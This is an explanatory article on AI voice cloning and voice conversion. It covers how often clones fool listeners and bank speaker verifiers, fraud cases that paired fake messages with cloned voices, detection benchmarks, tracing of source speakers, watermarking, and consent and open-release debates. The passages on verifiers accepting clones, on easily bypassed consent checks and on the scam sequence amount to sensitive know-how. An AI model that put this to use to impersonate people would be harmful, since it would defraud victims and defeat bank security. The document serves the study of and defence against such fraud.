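Nearly all these listeners were strangers to the speakers. Even with public figures, Tang and Groh's listeners failed to name the speaker in 78.4% of trials. Phone fraud, however, often depends on the victim knowing the voice well. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised a familiar speaker behind a cloned voice, but did not carry over their whole impression of that person to the character who spoke with it. They compared the clone with the original and noticed mismatches. Familiarity therefore lets listeners recognise the speaker,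 but also gives them more to check the voice against. None of these experiments tested listeners under the stress of a supposed emergency, and Barrington and colleagues expect people who aren't concentrating on the voice to be easier to fool.

These experiments also tested cloning from text. The results should apply fairly well to the timbre of converted speech, since the two methods can share a decoder. They apply less well to its delivery, which in most converters comes from the source speaker.

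### Whether a verifier accepts it

Some banks and phone services use speaker verification in place of a password. Van Niekerk and colleagues counted it as a success when a verifier couldn't distinguish their converted speech from genuine recordings, but the same result at a bank would mean its security check had failed.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that a leading speaker verifier wrongly accepted genuine speech from other people only 0.01% of the time, but accepted clones from all three tested systems at high rates. The clones' average similarity to the target speaker was above 0.55, while genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The 0.01% rate covers only errors between real people, so it doesn't indicate how often the verifier will accept cloned speech.

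*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that in a test of early voice conversion tools, verifiers accepted 80% to 90% of the converted speech, and human listeners were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A more recent text-to-speech system got past high-security verifiers in 82.7% of attempts. The survey notes that the early test left out background conditions and other languages, and that the recent one did little to test how transmission changes the sound before it reaches the verifier. Both acceptance rates are for the verifier alone, so a bank that adds a separate detector of synthetic speech or a second form of identification would have a lower rate of successful impersonation.

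Verifiers seem to accept clones more readily than people do. Tang and Groh used only real recordings to fit a line that predicted listeners' answers from a model's similarity score, then applied it to clones and blends of two voices. For all eleven speech models, synthetic voices with high scores convinced fewer listeners than the line predicted. Tang and Groh suggest training a verifier on human judgments so that it would flag clones that a person would hear as somebody else. It would still pass the clones that people accept, which were more than half of those in their test.

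### The story and the missing check

Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million ($108 million) to a scam that used an imitated voice to back up a fake message. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, the chairman received a WhatsApp message in February that seemed to come from the head of the parent bank and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The chairman then got a call from someone who seemed to be a senior partner at a well-known law firm, whose voice the callers had replicated with AI. After the call, the chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

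The voice confirmed a story that the message had already set up. The chairman may not have known the lawyer's voice well, in which case a rough likeness would have been enough.

An indictment in New York describes almost the same sequence. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the court documents. A company's accounting staff received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and mentioned a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the defendants allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. They then referred the employee to a member of the group who impersonated a lawyer at a major firm and gave the payment instructions. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part.

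The fake kidnapping in Arshad's report needed only a few seconds of voice. A mother in Martinez, California, heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing and apologising. The caller then cut the voice off, gave the orders himself, told the mother not to speak, and kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work all day, which the mother learned only when she rang her. Almost any copy of the voice might have worked, because the mother never had a conversation with it and the caller gave her no chance to check.

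A man quoted in TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* got a call from someone posing as his wife. The caller said she had left her wallet behind and needed a card number to pay for petrol. He thought the voice sounded exactly like his wife's apart from an odd cadence. The deception failed because his wife was at home with him and her car was electric.

A small calculation shows how much each condition matters. Suppose fraudsters contact 1,000 companies, the voice convinces six employees in ten, one in ten of those believes the story, and one in five of those pays without checking. The success rate is

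0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2%

or 12 companies. Only the first number has any experimental basis, in Tang and Groh's 59%. If the voice were as convincing as a genuine recording in the same test (69%), the fraudsters would get about 14 payments instead of 12. If the share who pay without checking fell by half, they would get six.

The calculation treats the conditions as independent, but they aren't quite. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know, so a more convincing imitation also makes the listener less likely to check. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, but a video call in which everyone else was a fake of a colleague overcame that doubt, and the employee paid out about $25.6 million.

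### What conversion adds to cloning from text

Cloning a voice from text requires someone or something to compose each reply before the voice can speak it. In voice conversion, a human caller hears the question and answers it aloud, and current systems deliver the answer in the target voice within about a fifth to half a second. The caller can interrupt, laugh at the right moment, and hesitate because they are thinking.

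Voice conversion weakens the advice to keep a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest this because they found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones, and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. But their unscripted clones came from a text-to-speech system reading transcripts of spontaneous answers, which such systems may do awkwardly. A converter would preserve a real speaker's spontaneity. Whether listeners do equally well against converted speech is an open question. I expect timing to help them less and habits perhaps to help them more, since the caller's habits are not the target's.

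The X user in TechRadar's article suspected a "voice filter" because the replies came too fast for AI. The guess is reasonable, but fast replies are weak evidence because conversational AI can now reply quickly too.

Voice conversion doesn't give the caller the target's knowledge, such as what happened at last week's meeting or the name of the family dog. The caller still has to invent the words. Conversion that changes only timbre also keeps the caller's accent, pace and pet phrases, which someone who knows the target well may notice but a slight acquaintance probably won't.

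Live voice conversion doesn't help impersonators reach more people either, because each call needs a person to speak, while a text-to-speech system can deliver the same message to any number of people. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of voters received a robocall in President Biden's voice that told them not to vote. The people behind it didn't have to answer questions, so live conversion would have given them no advantage.

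### Losses, and what case reports establish

Prosecutors allege losses of $129 million in the New York case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's name for what most people call AI. Police arrested two of the defendants in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and the American extradition requests were still pending when prosecutors unsealed the indictment on November 5. The charges, which are still unproven, include wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. ABC News reports that the three allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The alleged victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

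The Fideuram figures come from Reuters' sources, as the bank declined to comment. Authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped recover about €53 million, and some €36 million is still missing. Reuters doesn't account for the other €6 million or so of the €95 million taken. Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national on suspicion of computer fraud. Reuters also mentions a 2025 case in which fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded a businessman to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later got back.

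The only figure for total losses across all victims comes from a survey. Arshad cites an estimate by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that scams cost 15 million American adults roughly $68 billion in 2025, and that 12% of the scams people reported involved AI or a deepfake. The product of these figures, about $8 billion, means very little because the 12% is a share of scams rather than money, and it covers every use of AI, including fake pictures. The 12% may also be too low, because victims don't always realise that a scammer used AI, or too high, because a frightened person may mistake a good actor on a bad phone line for AI.

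Case reports seldom establish which technique the criminals used. "AI to mimic the voice" could mean cloning from text, conversion through discrete units, conversion through continuous features, or a clip prepared in advance. The Biden robocall is unusually well documented. Barrington and colleagues identify the man who made the audio and the commercial cloning service he used, and they report his $150 fee and the $6 million fine for the consultant behind the call. But they don't specify whether the man typed the script or spoke it.

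None of the cases described here can be tied to discrete units. Making that connection would require the criminals' software, or a good recording and an analyst who could recognise the traces of a particular system. Victims rarely record the call, and the X user regretted not having done so. Research on what unit-based systems can do makes their use in voice fraud plausible, but doesn't establish that they were used in these cases.

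### Harms without a fraud

The person whose voice is copied is a victim too, even when no one loses money. A harasser can fabricate a recording of someone making insults, a confession or sexual remarks and send it to that person's employer or family. This is impersonation when the recipients believe the recording is real. But a humiliating recording can hurt its target even if everyone knows it is fake, so this definition of impersonation covers only part of the harm.

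Voice actors can also lose work when nobody is deceived, for example if a publisher openly uses a synthetic narrator. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* mentions advertisers and social media influencers who want a lot of speech at low cost. Unlike cloning, conversion still needs a performer. One actor could play every part in an audiobook in a different voice, which would keep that actor employed but leave the rest of the cast without a job. A well-known actor might be able to sell the use of their voice without performing, but an unknown actor has little to sell except the performance.

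Some of the loss may be personal. *When voices can be cloned*, a paper on singers, cites brain studies in which people processed their own voice as highly relevant to themselves, though it notes that these studies alone do not show that cloning threatens anyone's identity. It also cites work in which people who speak through a device judged AI voices partly by whether they recognised themselves in them. For these people, a synthetic voice can become part of who they are.

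Good fakes also make it easier to dismiss real recordings. A politician caught on tape can claim the recording is a clone, and the listening experiments suggest that many people would find that claim believable. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners classified about a third of the genuine voices as AI-generated. The other team played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners who heard them among generic synthetic voices labelled them human 81% of the time, compared with 62% for those who heard them among clones.

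Suspicion is also usually mistaken when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in a hundred uses a clone, and people are as accurate as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' test. Out of 10,000 calls, they would correctly suspect 61 of the 100 clones and wrongly suspect about 3,230 of the 9,900 genuine callers, so about 98% of their suspicions would be wrong. People who aren't expecting AI presumably suspect fewer genuine callers than these listeners did, but they would also miss more clones.

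## Detecting converted speech and tracing who spoke

Listeners accept many cloned voices as real and wrongly suspect many genuine callers, so banks, broadcasters and investigators use software. It can try to determine whether a machine generated the speech, which system was used and, if it was a voice converter, who was speaking into it.

Detecting synthetic speech requires examples of genuine and synthetic recordings. Identifying the system that produced it requires samples of that system's output. Finding the source speaker, the person whose speech was converted, requires an earlier recording of that person for comparison. This last task applies only to voice conversion, because cloning from text has no source speaker. Identifying the system is usually called "source tracing", and identifying the person is usually called "source speaker tracing".

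### How a detector learns the traces

Developers train a spoofing detector on recordings labeled genuine or synthetic, so that it scores the genuine ones higher. Some detectors take the waveform as input and others a mel spectrogram. The strongest use vectors from a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, the same kind of model that supplies discrete speech units. Nobody specifies what the detector should look for, so it learns whatever separates the genuine recordings from the synthetic ones.

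In a code-based converter, such differences can arise in the vocoder or the quantiser. The vocoder can leave flaws in the detail it fills in, and its few fixed lengthening steps can leave regular patterns that a throat and mouth would not produce. The quantiser can flatten the melody and produce wrong consonants, but these are weaker signs, since many people speak flatly. *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists detectors based on breathing, pauses and emotional expression.

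Copy synthesis is one way to train a network to detect the traces a vocoder leaves in speech. Developers compute the spectrogram of a genuine recording and use a vocoder to rebuild the sound from it. The network trains on both versions, which have the same words, speaker and room, so it can only learn to tell them apart by what the vocoder changed.

If the real and synthetic recordings are not carefully matched, a network may learn to tell them apart by an accidental difference in how they were collected. For example, if all the synthetic recordings began with a shorter silence, the length of the silence would separate the two sets in training but would not help with recordings that lack this difference.

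### ASVspoof 5

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of the fifth in a series of public competitions in detecting spoofed speech. The genuine speech comes from audiobook readers who used their own equipment. Contributors built text-to-speech and voice conversion systems and tuned many of them against stand-in detectors to make the fakes harder to catch. The 16 attacks in the test set don't appear in the training set. The test for stand-alone detectors has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones. The organisers applied phone, music or neural compression to some of both, and cut the silence from the beginning and end of each test recording.

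Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report the results of 53 teams. Some entries used only the competition's training data, while others built on models pretrained on outside speech, which helped a great deal. In a second task, which combined spoofing detection with speaker verification, the best error score was 0.28 without pretrained models and 0.07 with them. Lower is better, and a system that accepts every caller scores 1.

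For detectors without pretrained models, the hardest attack to detect was one of the oldest methods, a text-to-speech system that joins snippets of real recordings. It uses no neural vocoder, so a network that has mainly learned vocoder traces has little to detect. The same attack was among the easiest to detect with pretrained models.

EnCodec was the hardest compression for detectors to handle. Its decoder rebuilds sound much as a vocoder does, so genuine speech picks up similar traces when it passes through such a codec. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and that neural speech enhancement might cause the same confusion. This is a problem for detecting unit-based conversion by its vocoder traces.

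Four of the five best teams in the pretrained group then ran their systems on older collections, with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings from each. The equal error rate (EER) here is the defender's kind, so lower is better:

| Test recordings | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
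| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In the Wild (celebrities and politicians, from online video) | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The 2015 fakes came from much cruder systems than those in ASVspoof 5, yet the error rates more than doubled. The detectors had adapted to one collection, and the quality of the fakes mattered less than whether they resembled the training data. Results from the 2021 competition had already suggested this. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that the best entry reached an EER of 1.32% on the telephone speech task, but that entrants did notably worse on compressed deepfakes in the final evaluation than in the preliminary round.

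A detector can make fewer errors on recordings from the internet than on other test sets. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on ASVspoof 5 alone and measured an EER of 2.5% on In the Wild, a set of internet recordings, 10.6% on ASVspoof 5's own test set and 21.7% on Codecfake, a collection of speech made with neural codecs. A single error rate for "real-world audio" is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a new recording.

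### Setting the threshold in advance

The EER is the error rate at a threshold that researchers can only find once they know which recordings are fake. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. The ASVspoof 5 organisers therefore also used a cost score:

DCF = β × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of spoofed recordings accepted)

β = (C₁ / C₂) × (1 − π) / π

Here C₁ is the cost of rejecting a genuine recording, C₂ is the cost of accepting a spoofed one, and π is the expected share of spoofed recordings. The organisers set C₁ = 1, C₂ = 10 and π = 5%, so β = 0.1 × 19 = 1.9.

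They encouraged teams to submit each score as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording is if it is genuine than if it is spoofed. The right threshold is then −ln β, or −0.64. The entry that best separated genuine from spoofed speech gave scores between 0 and 1, all above this threshold, so it would have accepted every recording, including the fakes. Converting each score y to ln(y / (1 − y)) removed most of the problem without retraining the network. A detector with an excellent EER can therefore be useless as delivered, although the fault is fairly easy to repair.

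### Generators that the detector has never met

King calls speech from a new kind of generator a fundamental problem for detection. Sharma and Wang (2026) tested this in *VoxENES 2026* with English and Spanish speech from seven text-to-speech systems and three voice converters, most of them released or updated in 2025. One converter combines HuBERT with a HiFi-GAN vocoder, as Polyak and colleagues did.

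Eight published models were tested on this speech without further training. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.0%, and four had EERs of 47% or more. One of these reached 57.9%, which is worse than guessing because the model tended to score fakes higher than real speech. The best model had trained on ASVspoof 5, but so had another that scored 51.5%, so the training data alone doesn't explain the difference. The best model did worse on converted speech (29.8%) than on text-to-speech (20.9%). On the hardest of the three converters, every model had an EER of at least 41%.

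MP3 compression raised the best model's EER from 26.7% to 48.4%. The comparison is uneven because Sharma and Wang processed only the synthetic recordings. Added noise lowered the same model's EER to 17.4%, perhaps because the noise made the fakes easier to identify. The MP3 result is harder to dismiss, because any trace of compression should also have helped the model identify the fakes, yet it did little better than guessing.

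Reported error rates are far lower for commercial detectors. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a developer's paper on its own product, lists four competitors with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on the ASVspoof 5 test data. It reports about one error in 1,300 recordings for the developer's own detector, whether the speech is a clean file or comes through WhatsApp, a mobile call or a Bluetooth headset. The vendors did not have to follow the competition's rules on training data, so their figures are not directly comparable with the entrants'. Sharma and Wang tested no commercial detectors, so it is unclear how well these products would detect speech from newer generators.

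Larger training sets may not solve the problem by themselves, as variety in speakers and generators seems to matter more than hours of audio. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) pooled several collections of recordings and found that a detector trained on a varied 3% of them did better than one trained on all of them.

Most benchmarks leave out the added difficulty of detecting fake speech in live calls. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most detectors expect a complete file, while speech in a call arrives a little at a time. Most research has also used neutral read speech, whereas the voice in a fake kidnapping call may be sobbing.

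### Kanade's discriminator

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their model, Kanade, for voice conversion, but say its output "can easily be detected". As evidence, they cite the last stage of training, in which they trained Kanade's decoder against a discriminator so strong that they had to weaken it severely.

This shows that the output differed from genuine speech in ways a network can learn, but not that a bank's detector would catch it. The discriminator trained on this one decoder's output throughout, while an independent detector might have had no examples of it. The discriminator also worked on mel spectrograms, before a separate vocoder turned them into sound and before any phone line could compress the result. Kanade's spectrograms were also blurry when this stage began, and the stage was meant to sharpen them, so it may have removed some of the flaws that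 made them easy for the discriminator to detect.

A fair test would use detectors trained without any of Kanade's output. It would run them on clean and compressed versions of converted recordings and report error rates for both. The VoxENES results show how poorly detectors can do on such a test. The remark is more plausible for a detector trained on samples from Kanade, which defenders can produce themselves because the system is open source.

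### When fakes are rare

When fakes are rare, most of the calls that listeners suspect are genuine, and so are most of the calls that software flags. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. Out of 100,000 calls, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so about 2% of the flagged calls are fake.

In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, d the share of fakes caught and f the share of genuine calls flagged, the share of flags that are correct is

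p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With rare fakes, f matters far more than d. Catching every fake would barely change the 2%, but halving f would nearly double it. The table applies error rates from the published tests to the same 100,000 calls, assuming that each rate holds for both kinds of error:

| Error rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (best model on VoxENES) | 71 | 28,971 | 0.2% |
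| 5% (the example) | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% (best of the four competitors) | 99.6 | 380 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,300 (Neural Defend's figure) | 99.9 | 77 | 57% |

Even at one error in 1,300, more than four flags in ten would fall on genuine callers.

The cost score leads to the same warning. If one call in 1,000 is fake, β rises from 1.9 to 99.9. The detector with 5% errors then scores 99.9 × 0.05 + 0.05, or about 5, while accepting every call scores 1. If accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine customer, a bank that hung up on every flagged caller would do itself about five times as much harm as a bank with no detector.

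The bank could respond to a flag by calling the customer back, which does much less harm than turning them away. The chance that a recording is fake before it is tested also varies between uses. If investigators had reason to think that half of a set of recordings were fake, the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time.

### Which system made it

Identifying the system that produced a recording could show that calls to several victims came from the same tool, or that the recording came from a converter and so has a source speaker to look for. The system is easier to identify if it is on a known list. A network can learn to assign each recording to one of several converters, just as it learns to separate genuine from synthetic speech.

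The list will never be complete, so the method also needs a way to answer "none of these". Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024*, describe a simple one. They average the embeddings of each known converter's output to get a centre for that converter. For a new recording, they measure the distance to the nearest centre and to the second nearest, and calculate

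R = (distance to nearest) / (distance to second nearest)

If the distances are 2 and 8, R is 0.25, and the recording clearly belongs with the nearest converter. If they are 5 and 6, R is 0.83, and the recording lies between two converters and belongs to neither. Li and colleagues treat a recording with an R of 0.4 or more as coming from an unknown converter. They chose this limit using only known converters, so it reflects how often the method recognises those converters and doesn't indicate how often it rejects new ones.

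A trace may also identify only a component rather than a product, because many converters use the same few vocoders and self-supervised models. According to Wang and colleagues, some researchers now ask only whether the same generator made two recordings, which can link cases without identifying the tool.

### Who was speaking

Traces of the source speaker's timbre that survive conversion can help identify that speaker. Accent and rhythm can also help. For example, if the source speaker habitually pauses before the last word of a sentence, the converted speech usually keeps those pauses.

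Ordinary speaker verification makes little use of these clues because the target's voice dominates the recording. Zhang and colleagues tested two standard verifiers on speech from seven converters, with 40 possible source speakers. Depending on the converter, one verifier ranked the true source speaker first in 2% to 11% of cases and the other in 10% to 23%. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

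To trace source speakers better, researchers train a network on many converted recordings, each labeled with its source speaker instead of its target. The network then has to rely on whatever remains of the source speaker rather than on the target's voice. The 2024 Source Speaker Tracing Challenge tested this approach on 16 converters. Systems had to decide whether the same person had spoken the originals of two converted recordings, which sometimes had different target voices.

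Li and colleagues provided a baseline trained on eight of the 16 converters. Its EER averaged 14.3% on those eight and 26.9% on the other eight. EERs for individual converters ranged from 6.7% to 45.4%, the latter hardly better than guessing. Whether a converter was in the training data doesn't fully explain the differences, since two that were included still gave about 30% and one that wasn't gave 9.5%. When the baseline was trained on only one converter, its EER for the others was often above 40%.

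The overall average was 20.6%. The winning entry, described in *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024), reduced it to 16.8%. It also trained the network to pick the true source speaker's embedding from a set that included several other people's, a task much like the one in contrastive predictive coding.

Zhang and colleagues' system, TRIDENT, adds two side branches to the network. One identifies the kind of converter, because different converters hide the source speaker in different ways. The other extracts the target's voice, and training pushes the main embedding away from that voice. TRIDENT ranked the correct source speaker first in 91.0% of cases, compared with 84.8% without the two branches, so most of the gain over ordinary verifiers comes from training on converted speech.

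| Test | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| 40 possible speakers, clean audio | 91.0% |
| The same, over an internet call | 89–90% |
| The same, over a mobile phone call | 79% |
| 100 possible speakers, four converters, clean audio | 81.5% |
| 40 speakers, one reference recording each instead of three | 79.8% |
| 40 speakers, 20 reference recordings each | 95.9% |

For the phone test, the researchers played the converted speech through a loudspeaker into one phone and recorded it from another at the far end of a real call. The 86% accuracy in their summary for telephone conditions is an average over the mobile call and two kinds of internet call. TRIDENT was also fairly accurate on recordings converted twice, reaching 82% when two different converters were used in a row. On genuine recordings, it named the real speaker in 98.5% of cases, so it rarely attributed unconverted speech to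 a hidden speaker.

An investigator would probably get worse results than these. TRIDENT had been trained on all seven converters in the main test. On converters it had not been trained on, it ranked the right person in its top five in 93% of cases, which is an easier standard. The main tests used up to 20 seconds of audio, and one second was far too little. Accuracy dropped noticeably on Chinese. The source speakers were audiobook readers, many of whom probably made all their recordings in one place with one microphone, so the network may partly match the room instead of the person.

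TRIDENT can also identify a speaker only if their voice is already on file. A ranking is useful for a short list of suspects, but a search through a large database again runs into the problem of rare events. TRIDENT's average EER on converted speech was 4.2%. At the threshold that gives this error rate, a search through 10,000 people would return about 420 who had nothing to do with the recording. A stricter threshold would return fewer of them but miss the right person more often.

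A converter may leak the source speaker's identity even if an ordinary speaker verifier can't detect it. In *Who is Speaking Actually?* (2023), a verifier matched only 1.84% of conversions to their source speakers out of 100 people, close to chance, and the researchers concluded that the converter had no leakage. But TRIDENT identified the source speaker in converted speech on which one standard verifier did about as badly, so a specially trained network might have matched more of the 2023 conversions.

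Tracing can also expose people who have good reason to hide their identity. *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion* (2025) finds that the source speaker can be identified with measurable confidence even when a system converts one fixed voice into another. The paper describes this as a privacy failure, because companies that sell synthetic voices must protect the source speakers. A witness whose voice a broadcaster has disguised faces the same risk.

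### Watermarks

Detection and tracing use marks left unintentionally. The developer of a voice system can also add a deliberate mark, called a watermark, that is too faint to hear, and give others a way to read it.

A classic method uses a secret key to generate a long random sequence w of +1s and −1s. The embedder adds a small multiple of it to the audio x:

yᵢ = xᵢ + α wᵢ

To read the mark, software with the same key multiplies each measurement by the matching value of w and averages the results:

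(1/N) Σ yᵢ wᵢ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ wᵢ + α

The speech is unrelated to the random sequence, so the first term on the right nearly cancels out. Its typical size is σ/√N, where σ is the typical size of the speech measurements. For ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz (N = 160,000), with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.002, the mark is 2% as large as the speech. The leftover from the speech is typically about 0.1/400 = 0.00025, so the mark is eight times as large as the leftover. If nothing has altered the audio, a detector with a threshold of six times the leftover's typical size would miss about 2% of marked recordings and wrongly report a mark in about one unmarked recording in a billion.

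The mark can also carry a message, such as a system or customer account number. For a 16-bit number, the embedder could divide the ten seconds into 16 stretches and encode one bit in each by keeping or flipping the sign of w. Each bit then has only 10,000 measurements, the mark stands out by a factor of two, and about one bit in 44 is read incorrectly. Designers therefore repeat the message or add error-correcting bits. Newer watermarks replace the fixed formula with two networks trained together. One hides the message and the other reads it after simulated compression and noise, so the hiding network learns to put the mark where it survives.

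*Who is Speaking Actually?* applies a related idea to the source speaker. Its converter builds in the information needed to trace that person, instead of relying on leakage.

Watermarks have a very low rate of false alarms, which gives them an advantage over detectors when fakes are rare, since almost every flag would be correct. But they only work if several parties cooperate. The developer has to embed the mark, and users have to be unable or unwilling to switch it off, which is hard to ensure once anyone can download and modify a model. Whoever holds the key has to provide a reader, and phone companies, platforms or banks have to run readers for many different watermarks and act on the results. Regenerating marked speech with another system can also remove the watermark.

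A missing watermark is not evidence that speech is genuine. A legal duty to label synthetic audio may lead commercial developers to add watermarks, but a fraudster can use a system that doesn't add them.

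## Consent, publication of models and the law

A watermark works only if the developer adds one, and most checks that a speaker agreed to be copied also depend on the developer. A person can let someone record them, train a network on the recording, imitate their voice, or use the imitation for a particular purpose, and permission for one doesn't imply permission for another.

Suppose a narrator records a novel for a publisher under a contract that covers the recording and its sale as an audiobook. The publisher later licenses its back catalogue to a laboratory, which trains a voice converter on it without her agreement. The publisher then hires a cheaper actor to read the sequel and converts the reading into her voice, using ten seconds of the first book as the reference recording. She could reasonably refuse this even if she had been happy to help train a speech recogniser. If she agrees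 to it for the sequel, the publisher still has no permission to use her voice in a political advertisement.

HuBERT was trained on recordings of more than 2,000 volunteer readers, but a converter built on it doesn't have to imitate any of them. A converter that takes the target voice from a reference recording can also imitate people whose recordings weren't in its training data. A company's promise not to train on customers' recordings therefore doesn't protect those customers from imitation.

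Copyright permission is also separate from a speaker's consent to voice conversion. The LJSpeech recordings, which supplied the target voice in several of the experiments above, come from LibriVox, whose volunteers release their readings into the public domain for anyone to reuse. But a reader who gave away her performance of a book didn't obviously agree to have her voice used for other people's sentences. It is even less clear that the celebrities in VoxCeleb1 agreed, since their speech was collected automatically from YouTube videos.

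Consent is easiest to withdraw when a company holds only a reference recording or a speaker embedding, which it can delete. Removing one person's contribution from a trained network is much harder, and nobody can remove it from copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Checking that the speaker agreed

Four of the six voice-cloning products in Consumer Reports' March 2025 test relied on a ticked box or a similar declaration. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), these four had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had consented. IT Brew (2025) reports that the researchers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee.

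The other two did somewhat more. One made the user record speech live instead of uploading a file, but the researchers easily got round this. The other required a spoken consent statement. IT Brew reports Consumer Reports' view that users could easily bypass this check, while NBC Miami calls it "somewhat effective". Price was no barrier either, with none of the six charging more than $5 for a custom voice, according to NBC Miami.

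Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* calls for a technical mechanism to confirm consent and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law. It covers only six products, and the companies may have changed their checks in the 21 months since.

A spoken statement of consent can name the purpose, which gives it one advantage over a ticked box even if it isn't secure. The narrator could say that she allows her voice only in this sequel, and the company would have a record to compare with later requests. OpenAI took a stricter approach in March 2024 with Voice Engine, which copied a voice from a 15-second sample. The company gave access to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. It also argued that any wide release should include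 a list of prominent people whose voices the system would block users from creating.

### Publishing the model

These checks work only while users must go through a company to use the model. Once developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a network, people can run the model on their own.

Developers of speech models differ in how much they release. Kanade is open source, and its paper discusses misuse. Meta published a paper on its Voicebox speech model in 2023 but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. It also described a classifier for recognising Voicebox's output. Microsoft treated its VALL-E 2 model as a research project and said it had no plans to build it into a product. Its statement on the model's risks recommended a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voices. Such statements make researchers consider misuse before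 they publish, but they don't bind later users of the method.

Supporters of open release point first to reproducibility. Most of the comparisons in the previous sections were possible because researchers could run each other's systems on the same recordings. When they can't, they have to rely on the tests the developer chose, and a converter's scores depend heavily on the test.

Detector research provides a second argument for publishing model weights. Detectors and tracing networks do poorly on systems they weren't trained on, so defenders need a lot of speech from new systems, in many voices and languages. They can produce it themselves if the weights are public. But training a detector requires only the recordings, so a developer could keep the weights private and publish a large set of converted speech instead. This would be enough for most detector training, though researchers couldn't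 make and test kinds of recordings the developer hadn't thought of.

The third argument concerns patients who are losing their speech. They can run an open model on their own computers without sending recordings to a company or losing the copied voice if the company closes. Restricted access can also help patients. Doctors at one of OpenAI's partners restored the voice of a young woman with a brain tumour, using the sound from a video she had made for a school project. Reusing a recording made for another purpose is harmless when the speaker is the person asking for the copy.

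Opponents of publication reply that nobody can recall a published model. A company can close a fraudster's account, but it can't delete a downloaded copy of the model from the fraudster's computer. They add that a licence forbidding impersonation won't deter people who ignore licences.

The disagreement over publishing voice conversion models is mostly about how much a new release adds to what impersonators can already do. If capable converters are already available to download, withholding one more may barely hinder criminals while depriving researchers of a baseline. That argument is weaker when the release brings something new, such as support for a language that earlier systems handled badly, or live conversion on an ordinary processor. It also leaves out the combined effect of many releases that each add little.

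Developers can publish some parts of a code-based converter and withhold others, because the parts carry different risks. A content encoder such as HuBERT can't imitate anyone by itself, and a decoder trained on one person's recordings can speak only in that voice. A decoder that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech makes impersonation easy. The case for publication therefore seems strong for encoders, units and decoders whose target speakers have agreed, and weakest for a finished live converter that can imitate any voice. Withholding the decoder makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, because a capable engineer could add the missing part.

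### Whom the rules reach

Laws on synthetic voices differ in whether they regulate making a tool, generating a recording, publishing it, or calling someone with it. The last column of the table covers a private person who downloads an open converter and uses it at home.

| Rule | Position | Whom it binds | Private person with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Developers and professional users | Generally not, if the use is personal |
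| US Federal Communications Commission ruling | Issued February 2024 | Callers who use AI voices | Yes, for phone calls |
| NO FAKES bill (US) | Reintroduced April 2025 | Publishers of imitations, platforms, some toolmakers | Would apply on publication |
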